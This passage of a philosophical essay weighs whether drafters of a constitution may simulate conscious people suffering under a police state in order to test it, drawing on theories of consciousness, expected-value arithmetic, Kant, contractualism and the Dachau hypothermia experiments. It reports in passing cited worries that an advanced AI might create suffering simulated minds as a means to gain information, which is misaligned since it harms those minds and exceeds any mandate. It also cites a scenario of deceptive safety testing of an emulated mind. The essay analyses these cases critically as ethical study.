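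Gidon and colleagues think several leading theories of consciousness give no reason for her to ever stop seeing green. According to integrated information theory, she would lose consciousness as soon as the replay began. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field imply that she might lose it only when the researchers took her brain apart. Gidon and colleagues note that the answer matters for studying severe pain. If a replay is conscious, replaying agony in an animal's brain would hurt the animal again, but if not, the animal could show every sign of agony while feeling nothing.

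Until someone settles this, the drafters have a practical reason to keep playback to a minimum, since they gain nothing by replaying a whole mind when they could read a summary of what it did. But playback cannot make the experiment harmless, because someone has to run the original simulation before there is a recording to play.

### Lookup tables and skipped steps

A lookup table appears to predict what a citizen would do without simulating her. The computer finds her situation in a list and reads off her response. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* illustrates how this differs from simulation with a small machine that has two memory cells, x and y, and displays x. At each step, x takes the old value of y, while y takes the old value of x and flips it if the input is 1. A table that lists the right display for every possible series of inputs would produce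 the same displays. But changing y inside the machine changes what it does later, and the table has no part that corresponds to y.

The paper argues that if consciousness depends on this internal organisation, a system can copy a conscious being's behaviour perfectly without being conscious. A recording resembles the real machine even less, because it covers only one series of inputs. The paper also describes a circuit that produces the right display but uses a new set of components for each step instead of reusing the same two cells. The paper leaves open whether this difference in organisation matters for consciousness.

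Someone still has to fill in the table. Suppose that each day one event, such as a visit from the police, either happens to a citizen or does not. After 30 days there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible histories. If the only way to learn her responses is to simulate her, the drafters would have to compute about 2.1 billion days of her life, or almost six million years, to cover a single month, even if they computed each shared beginning only once. Making the table could therefore cause an enormous amount of suffering, even if using it causes none.

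Other programs save work by skipping steps. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* discusses Hashlife, a fast method for running Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. In each step, a square can affect only itself and the squares next to it. The contents of a block eight squares wide are therefore enough to determine what its middle will look like two steps later. Hashlife stores this result and reuses it when the same block appears again, instead of computing the steps. By joining blocks into larger ones, it can eventually skip a very large number of steps at once.

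Hashlife saves the most work where a pattern repeats exactly. Empty land might repeat this way, but a person's brain almost never would. The drafters could save more by sharing history between runs. If a hundred runs of 300 years are identical for the first 200, the drafters can compute those years once and then branch, simulating 10,200 years instead of 30,000. This would prevent a good deal of suffering if each repetition of the same experience adds to the total. Some philosophers doubt that it does, and on their view computing the shared years a hundred times would be no worse than computing them once.

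Faster methods can also add suffering that nobody notices. In a technique called Time Warp, processors run ahead without waiting for one another. If a processor receives data about an event too late, it goes back and reruns the period the event should have affected. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* points out that a simulated person could therefore suffer the same painful injury two or more times, even though the finished record would show it only once.

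In the short story *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, a vengeful djinn simulates a man's suffering moment by moment, then finds an equivalent form of the equations that gives the man's state at any time without computing the moments in between. The djinn begins to wonder how many moments it has to compute before the man suffers, and whether writing down the equations would be enough. If it were, imagining slightly different equations would be enough to make him happy, which the djinn cannot believe.

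The drafters face a practical limit that the story leaves out. The djinn can do infinitely many calculations in a finite time, though it still finds converting the equations exhausting. If a process is computationally irreducible, converting its equations would save no work, so a computer that seemed to jump to the answer would have done the same amount of calculation in another form. Nobody knows whether that calculation would contain the man.

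### Hiding the computation

Homomorphic encryption also lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is encrypted too, and only someone with the key can read it. This differs from loading John Smith's encrypted states off a disk, because the computer calculates each new state.

The post *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* assumes that an ordinary digital computer can be conscious, and argues that the encryption would not remove any experience. Encrypting the program while the key lies next to the computer seems to matter no more than running it inside another program. Moving the key a centimetre away should make no difference, nor should moving it a light year away in many small steps. Destroying the key there should not matter either, unless a mind can depend on a faraway event that has no effect on it. The victim would therefore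 still exist after the key was destroyed, though nobody could find or help her.

*Morality of Doing Simulations Is Not Coherent*, another LessWrong post, proposes a different disguise. The experimenter adds the data describing a person to the data describing some rocks, runs the mixture forward by an hour, and subtracts what would have happened to the rocks. This gives the right answer, though the data never looked like a person. Readers replied that if the mathematics allows this separation, the experimenter has simulated the person and the rocks side by side. The writer later agreed and withdrew the argument. If the drafters disguised their police state in either way, they would mainly make it harder to inspect.

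### Switching off the pain

*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a benevolent AI could simulate the past but switch off people's experience whenever their pain became too intense. They would behave as before and later have bleak memories of pain they never felt.

Whether a simulation can leave out suffering and still predict behaviour depends on how experience affects behaviour. If the feeling of pain helps to cause a simulated prisoner's behaviour, removing it will change how she behaves unless the program replaces it with something that has the same effects. The substitute would have to make her scream, bargain, betray a friend and remember all of it, exactly as pain would have done. Many philosophers think that anything that plays the same causal role as pain is pain. On their view, the simulation would either get her behaviour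 wrong or make her suffer.

An argument by David Chalmers supports this view. Suppose engineers gradually replace a person's brain with a simulation that behaves identically. If the simulation is not conscious, the person's experience must either fade slowly or vanish suddenly, and both seem implausible. If it faded, a person in pain would keep insisting that the pain was unbearable while hardly feeling it.

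If integrated information theory is right, however, a simulated person could behave like a real one without feeling anything. The drafters could then run the interrogations, or the whole country, on ordinary chips without making anyone suffer. A simulated prisoner's account of her suffering would be false. But if the simulation were accurate enough, she would use the same words as a real prisoner, and those words would be good evidence of what a real prisoner would have felt.

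Even if the method works, it deals only with the worst moments. A prisoner who becomes conscious again after an interrogation still remembers it, and may dread the next one for years. Much of the misery under total surveillance could be tiredness, loneliness and constant caution, which might never be intense enough to trigger the switch. To remove that misery too, the drafters would have to switch off the inhabitants' consciousness for most of their lives.

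### Does a closed simulation only display a world?

The physicist Markus Müller (2019) reaches a much more permissive conclusion in *Law without law*. His theory starts with what an observer experiences and treats the external world as something to explain. It defines an observer as a state containing everything the observer perceives and remembers, rather than as an object in the world. Given the present state, the theory assigns a probability to each possible next state, with higher probabilities for states that fit a simple pattern. It treats these states as abstract structures, like numbers, so nobody can create or destroy them.

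Müller applies this to Alice, a simulated guinea pig happily eating cabbage. Her present state is x, and y is a state of suffering. The simulation moves her from x to y with a high probability, P_sim(y|x), but the probability that matters for Alice is P(y|x), the chance that she will actually experience y next. Müller considers running the simulation acceptable if P(y|x) is close to zero or would be just as high without the simulation.

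Müller argues that a closed simulation, whose only inputs are its program and random numbers, always meets one of these conditions. At first, Alice's data are too simple for the simulation to determine what she experiences, so P(y|x) can stay low whatever the program shows. If the simulation runs for long enough, P(y|x) approaches P_sim(y|x), but he attributes this to the mathematical fact that a simple process leads from x to y, which is true whether or not anyone runs that process. On his account, a closed simulation "merely displays" a world, and running one harms Alice no more than watching a documentary harms the soldiers in it.

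An open simulation is different because its operators talk to the inhabitants or intervene in their lives. The operators then become part of the process that determines what Alice experiences, so torturing her is a real mind crime. Müller advises people not to talk to a simulation, and to be kind if they do.

This argument applies regardless of a simulation's purpose or how many people are in it, so it implies that someone could run a closed torture chamber for fun without harming anyone inside. It also implies that running a closed paradise would do its inhabitants no good. The comparison with a documentary assumes what is in dispute. The soldiers suffered before anyone watched the film, but only someone who already accepts Müller's theory has reason to think that Alice would have suffered if nobody had run the program.

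*Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* leans toward a similar idea, that every world mathematics can describe already exists. A commenter there objects that even if every possible punch exists somewhere, that doesn't help someone who has just thrown one find out whether it hurt.

The drafters could not rely on Müller's argument even if they accepted his theory. His reasoning about closed simulations requires the simulated world to be a simple process that is independent of ours. The drafters would fill theirs with data about a real population and a real constitution, so it probably would not qualify. To rescue the inhabitants after the experiment, they would also have to intervene, which would open the simulation and make them responsible for what happened next. Müller himself says that his postulates are incomplete and that his theory makes no direct claims about consciousness, so it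 would be rash to simulate a police state on the basis of that theory.

### How bad were the years in between?

A shortcut can remove the information the drafters wanted. In the discussion of *Morality of Doing Simulations Is Not Coherent*, one reader objects that two histories can end in the same state even though only one included torture. Someone who sees only the end state cannot tell how bad the history was. A constitution that led to a stable, prosperous country in its eightieth year might look excellent if nobody could see the forty years of terror in the middle.

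The post's writer replied that anyone who learns how the world looks after torture must produce some information that approximates a simulation of the torture. But the writer thought the experimenter could dilute this information as much as they liked, reducing its moral weight in proportion. This assumes that consciousness comes in degrees and that a faint trace of suffering matters only a little. Even if that is true, a very large number of faint traces could add up.

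A better reply for the drafters is that they can use a coarse model instead of simulating every moment or skipping to the end. It can move forward a month at a time and count arrests, deaths and people in solitary confinement without representing what any of them thinks. If it predicts that 40,000 people would each spend six months in solitary confinement, the drafters can ask former prisoners what that is like. The model only has to estimate how much suffering of a known kind there would be, because people who have already gone through it can describe how bad it is.

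This works less well for total mutual surveillance, because no one has lived under it. The drafters could combine what they know about prison, censorship and village gossip, but they would have to guess how these experiences change when they happen together and never stop.

### What each kind of lesson requires

Structural lessons are the ones the drafters are most likely to learn without simulating people who suffer. They can often model whether emergency powers spread or a court loses its independence using quantities that leave out people's inner lives. They would still have to check the model against real societies, and it would be little help in cases where one person's decision changed the course of events.

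A simulation can predict how groups will make familiar choices, such as how many clerks will inform on others if they are rewarded for it. Prediction becomes riskier when the drafters want to know how people would respond to something new. For example, residents under total surveillance might invent a form of protest that no one has thought of. A model that could invent such a protest would need citizens who reason and imagine, and it would be much harder to certify them as nonpersons.

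To learn what a kind of suffering is like, the drafters can rely on testimony if people have already been through something similar. For a new kind of suffering, they would need a simulation that produces accurate reports without feeling anything. Integrated information theory implies that such a simulation could run on ordinary hardware. If the theory is wrong, the same simulation could contain many victims, and the drafters couldn't tell from its reports.

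Evaluative lessons are the hardest to get this way. To predict whether a woman who had lived both with and without privacy would choose surveillance again, a program would have to work out what she remembers, how the two lives changed her, and which of her reasons she would still accept on reflection. The drafters could estimate her answer from surveys of people who have moved between freer and less free countries. But to get her own considered judgement about a way of life that nobody has tried, they would probably have to build something very close to her.

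## Could the knowledge be worth the suffering?

Suppose the drafters have tried every victimless method they have the resources for and still do not know whether their constitution leads to tyranny. They could learn more by simulating people in enough detail that they could suffer under it. To help them decide whether to do this, an economist would estimate the value of information, which is the expected gain from the better decisions a finding allows. A finding that could not change anyone's decision has no value in this sense, however interesting it is.

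In Saad's example of how large the gain could be, simulations might lead to a psychological treatment that nobody would otherwise discover and that reduces future suffering by 1%. If trillions of people would have benefited, failing to find it would be a catastrophe, even though each would lose only a little. A warning that prevents a permanent tyranny could be worth much more to each person it protects.

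### A calculation in favour

Suppose, for illustration, that a constitution will govern 10 billion people for 1,000 years, or 10^13 person-years, and has a 5% chance of making life terrible for everyone under it. The expected number of bad person-years is then 5 × 10^11. Suppose also that victimless methods would detect a terrible constitution 70% of the time, and harmful runs 80% of the time. If the drafters heed every warning and adopt a decent constitution instead, harmful runs avert an extra tenth of the expected bad person-years, or 5 × 10^10.

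The drafters get this result by simulating 100 societies of 100,000 people for 50 years each. If every year is bad, the harm is 100 × 100,000 × 50, or 5 × 10^8 bad person-years, and the benefit is a hundred times as large.

A defender of the runs can add that refusing to do them also has victims. If the drafters fail to detect a tyranny, the people who live under it will not have consented to it, just as the simulated people did not consent to theirs, and there will be far more of them. The drafters also cannot say that they are merely declining to help, because they will impose the constitution.

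The amount of suffering also depends on what the drafters simulate. If they run only their own draft, which is probably fine, most of the inhabitants will have decent lives. With a 5% chance that the draft is terrible, the expected suffering falls to 2.5 × 10^7 bad person-years. It reaches the full amount when they deliberately run variants they expect to fail, to learn why those variants fail.

### What would cancel the benefit

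The result depends heavily on how much better harmful runs are at detecting a terrible constitution. If they detect one 70.1% of the time instead of 80%, they avert only 5 × 10^8 extra bad person-years, exactly as many as they cause. Nobody could measure the difference that precisely, because there is no collection of permanent constitutions to test the methods on. Harmful runs might even be worse at detection. Saad warns that simulations of catastrophic risks could lead to wrong conclusions and therefore misguided precautions, and the Stanford prison experiment shows how long people can believe a wrong conclusion.

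The result also depends on whether the choice is permanent. If people can reverse it after 10 years, a terrible constitution harms them for 10 years instead of 1,000, and the benefit again falls to 5 × 10^8. The drafters could therefore remove most of the case for harmful runs by letting citizens amend the constitution after a decade. They would have to make sure that a government could not ignore this right, but how to do that is a structural question, the kind victimless methods are best suited to. Some choices, such as sending out colony ships that nobody can recall, are permanent whatever anyone writes down, but a constitution is permanent only if its drafters make it so. They should not use a danger they could remove as a reason to create victims.

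The findings might also be misused. Saad notes that a totalitarian regime could use simulations of how values change to make its own values permanent. If the research made a tyranny of the same size and length half a percentage point more likely, it would add 5 × 10^10 expected bad person-years and cancel the whole benefit.

### How many runs are enough?

Each run in the example produces 5 million bad person-years, so the drafters should ask what they would learn from each one. If they run a variant n times to estimate how often it fails, and every run fails, the 95% lower confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.05^(1/n). That is the rate p at which the chance of n independent runs all failing, p^n, equals 5%. The same calculation applies to repeated colonies like Universe 25.

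| Runs, all of which fail | 95% lower bound on the failure rate | Bad person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 million |
| 5 | 55% | 25 million |
| 10 | 74% | 50 million |
| 59 | 95% | 295 million |
| 100 | 97% | 500 million |

The second run adds the most, raising the bound from 5% to 22%. Each later run adds less than the one before but hurts its inhabitants just as much. The last 41 runs raise the bound by only two percentage points, and more than four million people suffer in them.

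Nobody would adopt a permanent constitution that fails more than half the time, so if the first five runs all fail, that is enough to reject it. The drafters would reject it whether it fails 55% or 97% of the time, so anyone who wants to continue to a hundred runs should have to name a decision that the other 95 could change.

Finding rare failures does require a long series of runs. If a draft goes wrong in one run out of a hundred, the drafters have only a 63% chance of seeing it go wrong at least once in a hundred runs. But on average, 99 of those societies would turn out well. A long series is therefore easiest to justify when the researchers expect few runs to end badly.

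*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) applies similar reasoning to an advanced AI whose goal is to fill the universe with happy simulated lives. The AI could run fewer or less detailed simulations of the past and use methods less likely to cause suffering, which might avoid most of the suffering it would otherwise create as a means to its goal. Gloor guesses that this might reduce the number of happy lives by no more than 15%. Gloor also points out that an AI with an ambitious goal has a reason to limit its research, since it needs the computing power for other things, while an AI whose goal is easy to achieve has plenty to spare. Drafters with cheap computers would also have computing power to spare, so they would need a rule to make them stop at five simulations.

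Someone might reply that repeated runs are less bad than they seem, because they repeat nearly the same lives. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether it would be worth emulating the same happy life many times. He imagines that researchers can scan the brain of a dying woman, Alice, and then emulate either her life a billion times or a billion different people once each. Kent finds it hard to reject the intuition that the billion Alices would be worth less, and considers the stronger view that repeating her life adds nothing. The same would apply to copies with tiny differences, such as a briefly altered shade of colour. If this were also true of misery, a hundred nearly identical dystopias might be hardly worse than one.

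Giving less weight to duplicate lives would not help the drafters much. They would learn almost nothing new from nearly identical runs, and runs that differ enough to be informative contain different lives. Kent's example also concerns a good life. Someone who thinks a second copy of Alice's happiness adds little may still think that torturing a second copy of her makes things worse.

### Stopping a run early

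The drafters could also end a run as soon as the society has clearly failed. If a police state takes over in year 20, stopping then instead of in year 50 spares each of the 100,000 inhabitants 30 years under it, or 60% of the run. The drafters would still owe the inhabitants a decent place to live afterwards.

Drafters who stop simulations early would lose some of what they wanted to know. Some tyrannies fall within a generation. If half of the societies that become police states by year 20 would have freed themselves by year 40, drafters who stop them all at year 20 will mistake long crises for permanent disasters. The BBC prison study left a similar gap because it ended early.

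One compromise is to let a few runs continue. If ten societies become police states in year 20 and the drafters stop eight of them, the total is 26 million bad person-years instead of 50 million. But two runs are weak evidence. Even if both are still tyrannies in year 50, the 95% lower bound on the share of police states that last that long is only 22%. A better first step is to take the numbers from each stopped run, such as how many officers the police have and how many citizens are in prison, and continue from there with a simple model that contains no people. The drafters would need the remaining years of a full run only if the model could not predict whether the regime would survive.

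Stopping a whole series early can also mislead. Suppose a variant fails 30% of the time. The chance that its first three runs all fail is 2.7%. But if the drafters run it up to twenty times and stop after three failures in a row, the chance of such a streak is about 31%. They should therefore choose a stopping rule before they start, and judge the results by that rule.

### If nobody knows whether the inhabitants are conscious

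Many people would multiply the harm by the probability that the inhabitants can suffer. If that probability is 10%, the expected harm of the hundred runs falls from 5 × 10^8 bad person-years to 5 × 10^7, and the benefit becomes a thousand times the expected harm.

This overstates the case if harmful runs are better than victimless methods only because their inhabitants have experiences to report. Then there is also only a 10% chance that the runs provide anything extra, so the expected benefit falls too and the ratio returns to a hundred to one. The discount favours the drafters only if the extra information comes from how the inhabitants behave and would be just as good if they felt nothing.

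If the inhabitants all have the same basic design, probably either all of them can suffer or none can. With a 10% probability that they are conscious, the drafters would therefore be taking a one-in-ten chance of making ten million people miserable, rather than making one million miserable for certain. People who judge actions by expected value treat the two as equivalent. Others will find the gamble reckless for the same reason that Bostrom's exterminators are reckless, and a smaller probability would make it less reckless but still blameworthy.

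Discounting also gives the drafters a reason not to investigate whether their simulated people are conscious, because the less they know, the more easily they can justify using them.

### When suffering matters more than happiness

The calculation adds up good and bad across everyone affected, so it will appeal most to consequentialists who accept such sums. Sotala and Gloor (2017) explain in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that classical utilitarians treat happiness and suffering as symmetrical. Classical utilitarians may therefore accept enormous suffering if even more happiness can't be achieved without it.

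Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing misery than to creating happiness. Some supporters think no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Others think it is important to make existing people happy but not to create new happy people. Sotala and Gloor list suffering created to gain information among the dangers of advanced AI. Such an AI might simulate people in enough detail that the simulated people are conscious, put them in various situations to study psychology and sociology, and destroy them afterwards.

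A suffering-focused view does not necessarily rule out harmful runs, because the drafters are weighing the suffering the runs would cause against the suffering they could prevent. Sotala and Gloor quote the philosopher David Pearce, who wrote that no amount of happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. His statement leaves open whether preventing a larger horror could justify a smaller one. Someone who wants only to minimize suffering, and who believes the drafters' figures, should want them to go ahead.

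Prioritarians think helping people matters more the worse off they are. They would reject the trade if the simulated people were so much worse off than the citizens of the real tyranny that a year of simulated misery counted more than a hundred times as much as a year of the citizens' misery. This seems unlikely when the simulation copies that tyranny.

Opponents of these simulations have a better argument, which concerns the experiments that might follow the first. A civilisation that accepts suffering as a way to get information would have to keep deciding which information is important enough. The first project might prevent a thousand-year tyranny, but later ones might be run for much smaller benefits, such as improving a tax code. If simulations are easy to run, the later projects could cause far more suffering than the first one prevented. Weighing the harms and benefits of a single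 experiment leaves this out.

### People who exist to be studied

The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. This allows a patient to use a surgeon as a means to get better, because the surgeon has agreed to operate and can refuse. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a set of rules for research on human beings, makes voluntary consent essential. The volunteers in the Minnesota Starvation Experiment knew its purpose and chose to take part, but the inhabitants of a simulated police state would not know that they were in an experiment and could not leave it.

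In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) apply this concern to an experiment with an unusually good purpose. They imagine a company testing Emma, a conscious emulation of a human mind, to make sure she will not endanger humanity. The company makes her think she has escaped into the real world, puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals change, and erases her memory when she makes the wrong choice. Bradley and Saad consider this grossly wrong by ordinary moral standards, even though the tests protect everyone else. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such minds and that developers should wait until the ethical problems are solved, which they do not claim is impossible.

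The drafters could reply that the simulated people would not exist without the experiment. Parents also create people who cannot consent, and nearly everyone's life includes some suffering. If life in the simulation is worth living overall, the people in it may be glad to exist.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) offers a way to judge this reply. Simulated people depend on their makers for everything they need, much as small children depend on adults, but they may stay dependent all their lives. Chomanski imagines a genie who tells a man named Balthasar that it can turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. If Balthasar accepts the offer, he will also get a device that controls the child's brain and can kill the child at the press of a button. He may accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but accepting would be wrong in a world where people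 enjoy hurting others, because someone will almost certainly abuse the power.

A simulated dystopia resembles the second world even if the drafters are kind and never touch the controls themselves, because they put the inhabitants under a government that they expect to abuse them. Parents who had a child to see what an abusive guardian would do could not defend themselves by saying that the child would otherwise not exist. Chomanski points out that people become less vulnerable when they can get what they need from several independent sources. The drafters could apply this by giving every inhabitant an outside protector and a way to leave, but then they would no longer be simulating the police state they wanted to study.

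Compensation is a more promising reply. When the run ends, the drafters could tell the inhabitants the truth and give each of them several centuries in a good society. The experiment might then benefit its subjects overall, if we simply add up their happiness and suffering. This is a strong reply to the complaint that their lives are bad, but it doesn't answer Kant's objection, because a person who pays for something after taking it has still taken it without permission. It also wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks that no later happiness makes up for torture.

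It would also matter whether the compensation was for the risk or for the harm. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* criticises a theory that can explain why people deserve compensation for facing a risk, but not why those who suffer the harm deserve compensation for it. If every inhabitant had the same chance of ending up in prison, an informer who prospered and the woman he denounced would receive the same compensation for the risk, though most people would think she deserves more.

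If the calculation is right, following Kant's rule could leave ten billion people under a tyranny that the drafters might have detected. A Kantian can answer that using people is a different wrong from failing to discover a danger. That answer is harder to defend here than usual, because the drafters would also have imposed the tyranny. But they can respect everyone involved by allowing the constitution to be amended, or by not imposing a permanent one until they can test it without victims.

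### Complaints that nobody can add together

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) gives an example in which someone can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann regardless of the number, because nobody else's complaint is as strong as hers. Rüger quotes the writer C. S. Lewis, who observed that when two people have a toothache, nobody feels the two pains combined.

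This does not immediately rule out harmful runs, because life under a real tyranny is at least as bad as life in a simulated one. If the drafters knew that the runs would prevent a tyranny, the strongest complaints for and against running them would be about equal. When complaints are about equally strong, Scanlon sides with the larger group, and far more people are on the side of running the simulations.

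But the drafters do not know this, and contractualists disagree about how to deal with risk. Rüger gives the example of a virus that threatens a million children. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. "Ex ante" contractualists judge by each child's prospects beforehand and choose the second vaccine, because it is the better bet for every child. "Ex post" contractualists judge by the likely outcome, in which some children die, and choose the first, because dying is worse than losing the use of a leg.

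Both approaches seem to count against the drafters. In the calculation, harmful runs reduce each future citizen's chance of living under an undetected tyranny from 1.5% to 1%, while each simulated person faces near-certain misery. The simulated people therefore have a much stronger complaint when we compare people's prospects beforehand.

Rüger favours the ex post approach, but thinks it should account for how likely the harms are. There is only a 0.5% chance that the constitution is terrible and that harmful runs would reveal this when victimless methods would not. In the other 199 cases out of 200, ten million simulated people suffer without saving anyone from this tyranny. The expected benefit is huge because the tyranny prevented in the remaining case would be so bad.

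A defender could ask everyone to choose whether to run the simulations without knowing who they will be. If real people live for 80 years, about 125 billion of them will live under the constitution, compared with ten million in the simulations. Someone who did not know which group they belonged to would have about a 1 in 12,500 chance of being simulated. The simulations would give them a 1 in 200 chance of escaping a tyranny, so they would choose to go ahead.

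Rüger has a case that makes this argument less convincing. A villain puts 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and offers a choice between shooting at the last box and shooting at the other 25. Shooting at the last box will kill the person inside. The other boxes have stronger glass that will stop the bullets, but flying splinters will leave the hostages slightly disfigured. If everyone can see that a woman called Zeta is in the last box, contractualists will save her. If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the last one. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, each hostage then has an expected score of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the last box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so all 26 would prefer him to shoot at the last box. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should make it right to let Zeta die.

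The drafters have even less excuse than someone who can't see into the boxes, because they create the simulated people for the purpose and know exactly who will be in the simulation. None of those people ever had a 12,499 in 12,500 chance of being an ordinary citizen.

A strict ban on adding up harms has implausible results too. Johann Frick, whose ex ante theory Rüger criticises, imagines a trapped miner whom rescuers can save only by spending money that could otherwise make the mine safer for others. With 100 other miners, the safety measures would save two lives on average, and Frick would still rescue the trapped man. With 1,000, they would save twenty, and Frick admits that at some number we should let the man die. Rüger thinks that a theory may not be worth much if it has to be supplemented with other considerations whenever it gives the wrong answer. But the example does suggest that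 numbers eventually matter, even to people who start by rejecting aggregation.

### How much would have to be at stake?

Many people think it is wrong to violate someone's rights unless the stakes are high enough, which is called a threshold view. On this view, killing one innocent person to save two would be wrong, but killing one to save a million might not be. In the drafters' example, the runs are expected to save about 625 million real people from tyranny, or roughly 62 for each simulated victim. Someone whose threshold is ten people saved per victim would allow the runs, but someone whose threshold is a thousand would not.

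Critics object that any exact threshold is arbitrary. Supporters can reply that many useful concepts have vague boundaries and that some cases are clear. No sensible threshold would allow the last 41 runs in the table, which raise the bound on the failure rate from 95% to 97%.

The threshold view has a more serious problem when the numbers are guesses. If harmful runs detect a terrible constitution 70.1% of the time instead of 80%, the number of people saved per victim falls from 62 to less than one. Drafters who want to go ahead could pass almost any threshold by choosing a more optimistic figure. They would therefore need evidence, gathered without harmful runs, that such runs detect more than victimless methods do.

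### Would we accept this from our own simulators?

In *Reality+*, Chalmers proposes a test in which we imagine ourselves as the simulated people. The test also works for a simulated dystopia. Suppose we learned that our world was a simulation whose makers had included the famines and death camps of the twentieth century to find out which institutions allow such things, and had then used the results to write a better constitution for themselves.

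The makers of a simulation might say that they matter more because they live at the top level of reality, or that our history matters less because it took them only an afternoon to run. Chalmers finds both kinds of excuse implausible, especially when we imagine being the ones simulated. A year in a camp would still feel like a year to the people inside, however quickly the simulation ran.

The best reply is that this test exposes bias but doesn't show that the trade is wrong. A consistent consequentialist would accept the trade from either side, and would say that our suffering was justified if it prevented a hundred times as much among our makers. But they could still object if we were the 97th run, and our makers had long since learned enough to reject the institutions they were testing.

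Another reply is that most of us are glad our world exists. Utopia or Dystopia's *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* (2013) quotes Bostrom's suggestion that advanced civilisations might ban simulations of their ancestors because the inhabitants suffer. Bostrom doubts that they would, since it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral. The post's counterargument is that they may have good ethical and scientific reasons to ban these simulations and to lose interest in them. Bostrom's doubt is reasonable for a world like ours, which contains much besides suffering, but it offers less support for creating worlds that someone chose because they expected them to go badly. People who are glad to exist are also not a fair sample, because many of history's worst victims did not survive to give their view.

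In Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan makes a similar complaint about God. He refuses to accept that any future harmony could justify the suffering of children, even if everyone eventually understands why it was necessary. He asks his brother Alyosha whether he would agree to make everyone happy in the end if it required torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says he would not.

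Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) is about people who benefit from another person's suffering. The happiness of the city of Omelas depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy basement. Everybody knows about the child. If anyone comforted it, the city would lose its prosperity and happiness. Most people are horrified at first but come to accept it. A few leave and never come back.

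As arguments, both stories rely on the reader's judgement about a single case, which may be mistaken. Rüger notes that many people care more about saving an identified person than an unidentified one, and doubts that this difference matters morally. Dostoevsky and Le Guin each describe one child vividly and the people who benefit only as a crowd. The answer would seem less obvious if sixty children were locked in Omelas's basements and the citizens could free them all by locking up one other child.

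This is closer to the drafters' position, since they want to prevent misery, not just make happy people happier. But their position is worse than Alyosha's because he is certain that the child's suffering will achieve its purpose, while they have a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a tyranny they would otherwise have missed. To match their choice, the citizens of Omelas would have to lock up a child knowing that doing so would probably free nobody. The stories don't prove that this is always wrong, but anyone who would do it needs better evidence than a rough estimate.

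### Suffering that is only temporary

Yudkowsky has warned against "temporarily" tolerating mind crime while an AI works out how to avoid it. He was thinking of a system that creates suffering minds while it designs one that does not. It might do tremendous harm before it finished, because there is no natural limit to how many people it could model. The drafters are proposing something similar, since they would cause suffering to learn how to prevent it.

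"Temporarily" can also mean decades for the inhabitants of a fast simulation. If it runs a thousand times faster than real life, they live through 50 years in about 18 days. An entire dictatorship could rise and fall between a supervisory committee's monthly meetings. In Bradley and Saad's scenario, one stage of Emma's testing takes the company less than two years but includes about ten million years of subjective time.

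The drafters could reply that their experiment, unlike Yudkowsky's AI, has a fixed size. Five runs with a strict time limit would be much less dangerous than a process that continues until it finds an answer. This is a fair reply if the limit holds, but Saad expects researchers to struggle to resist another run when it would help their careers and the risk from any single run is tiny. The drafters would feel a similar temptation, since the harm from each extra run is only a ten-thousandth of the benefit they originally calculated. Before creating the first inhabitant, they would need to fix the number of runs and the conditions for ending each one, and give someone who gains nothing from the results the power to stop the experiment.

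## What have the disputes over data from unethical experiments shown?

A limit on the number of runs can protect people before an experiment starts, but not after somebody has run it. Since 1945, doctors and scientists have argued about what to do with tainted data, which are results that researchers obtained by seriously wronging the people they studied. The longest argument has been about measurements that Nazi doctors made on prisoners in ice water.

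### Ice water at Dachau

During the Second World War, German pilots who came down in the North Sea often died of hypothermia (a body temperature of 35°C or below), some of them after rescuers had pulled them out alive. The air force wanted to know how long a man could survive in cold water and how best to warm him afterwards. According to *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, by the physiologist Robert Pozos, German scientists had already learned a good deal from animals. A team in Munich found that chilled guinea pigs did better when warmed quickly, as a Russian scientist had reported in 1894.

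In August 1942 three doctors, Holzlöhner, Finke and Rascher, began similar experiments on prisoners in the Dachau concentration camp. They used a tank two metres long, wide and deep, and added ice to keep the water between 2.3 and 12°C. Some prisoners wore flying suits and life jackets, and others were naked. The doctors recorded the prisoners' temperature and heartbeat and analysed their blood and urine. They then tried to warm them by methods including hot baths, blankets, massage and contact with women they had forced to take part. Holzlöhner told a colleague that the prisoners' obedience had amazed him, but the Nazis would have immediately executed any prisoner who protested.

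The doctors reported that baths of 40 to 50°C worked best and blankets worst. They also found that body temperature keeps falling after a person leaves the water, which helped explain why some pilots died after their rescue. Pozos points out that scientists already knew most of these results from animals. He thinks the team could have learned most of them without killing anyone, by cooling air force volunteers by two or three degrees.

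Nobody knows how many people the experiments killed. Leo Alexander, an American army doctor who investigated them in 1945, counted 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths. Rascher's assistant, Walter Neff, said there were 280 to 300 victims, of whom 80 to 90 died. *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, by the bioethicist Arthur Caplan (2021), gives 300 to 400 victims and about 80 deaths. Part of the gap may come from killings after the official programme ended. Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte, a Bavarian history institute, reports that Rascher murdered more prisoners to get autopsy findings for a conference and his postdoctoral thesis.

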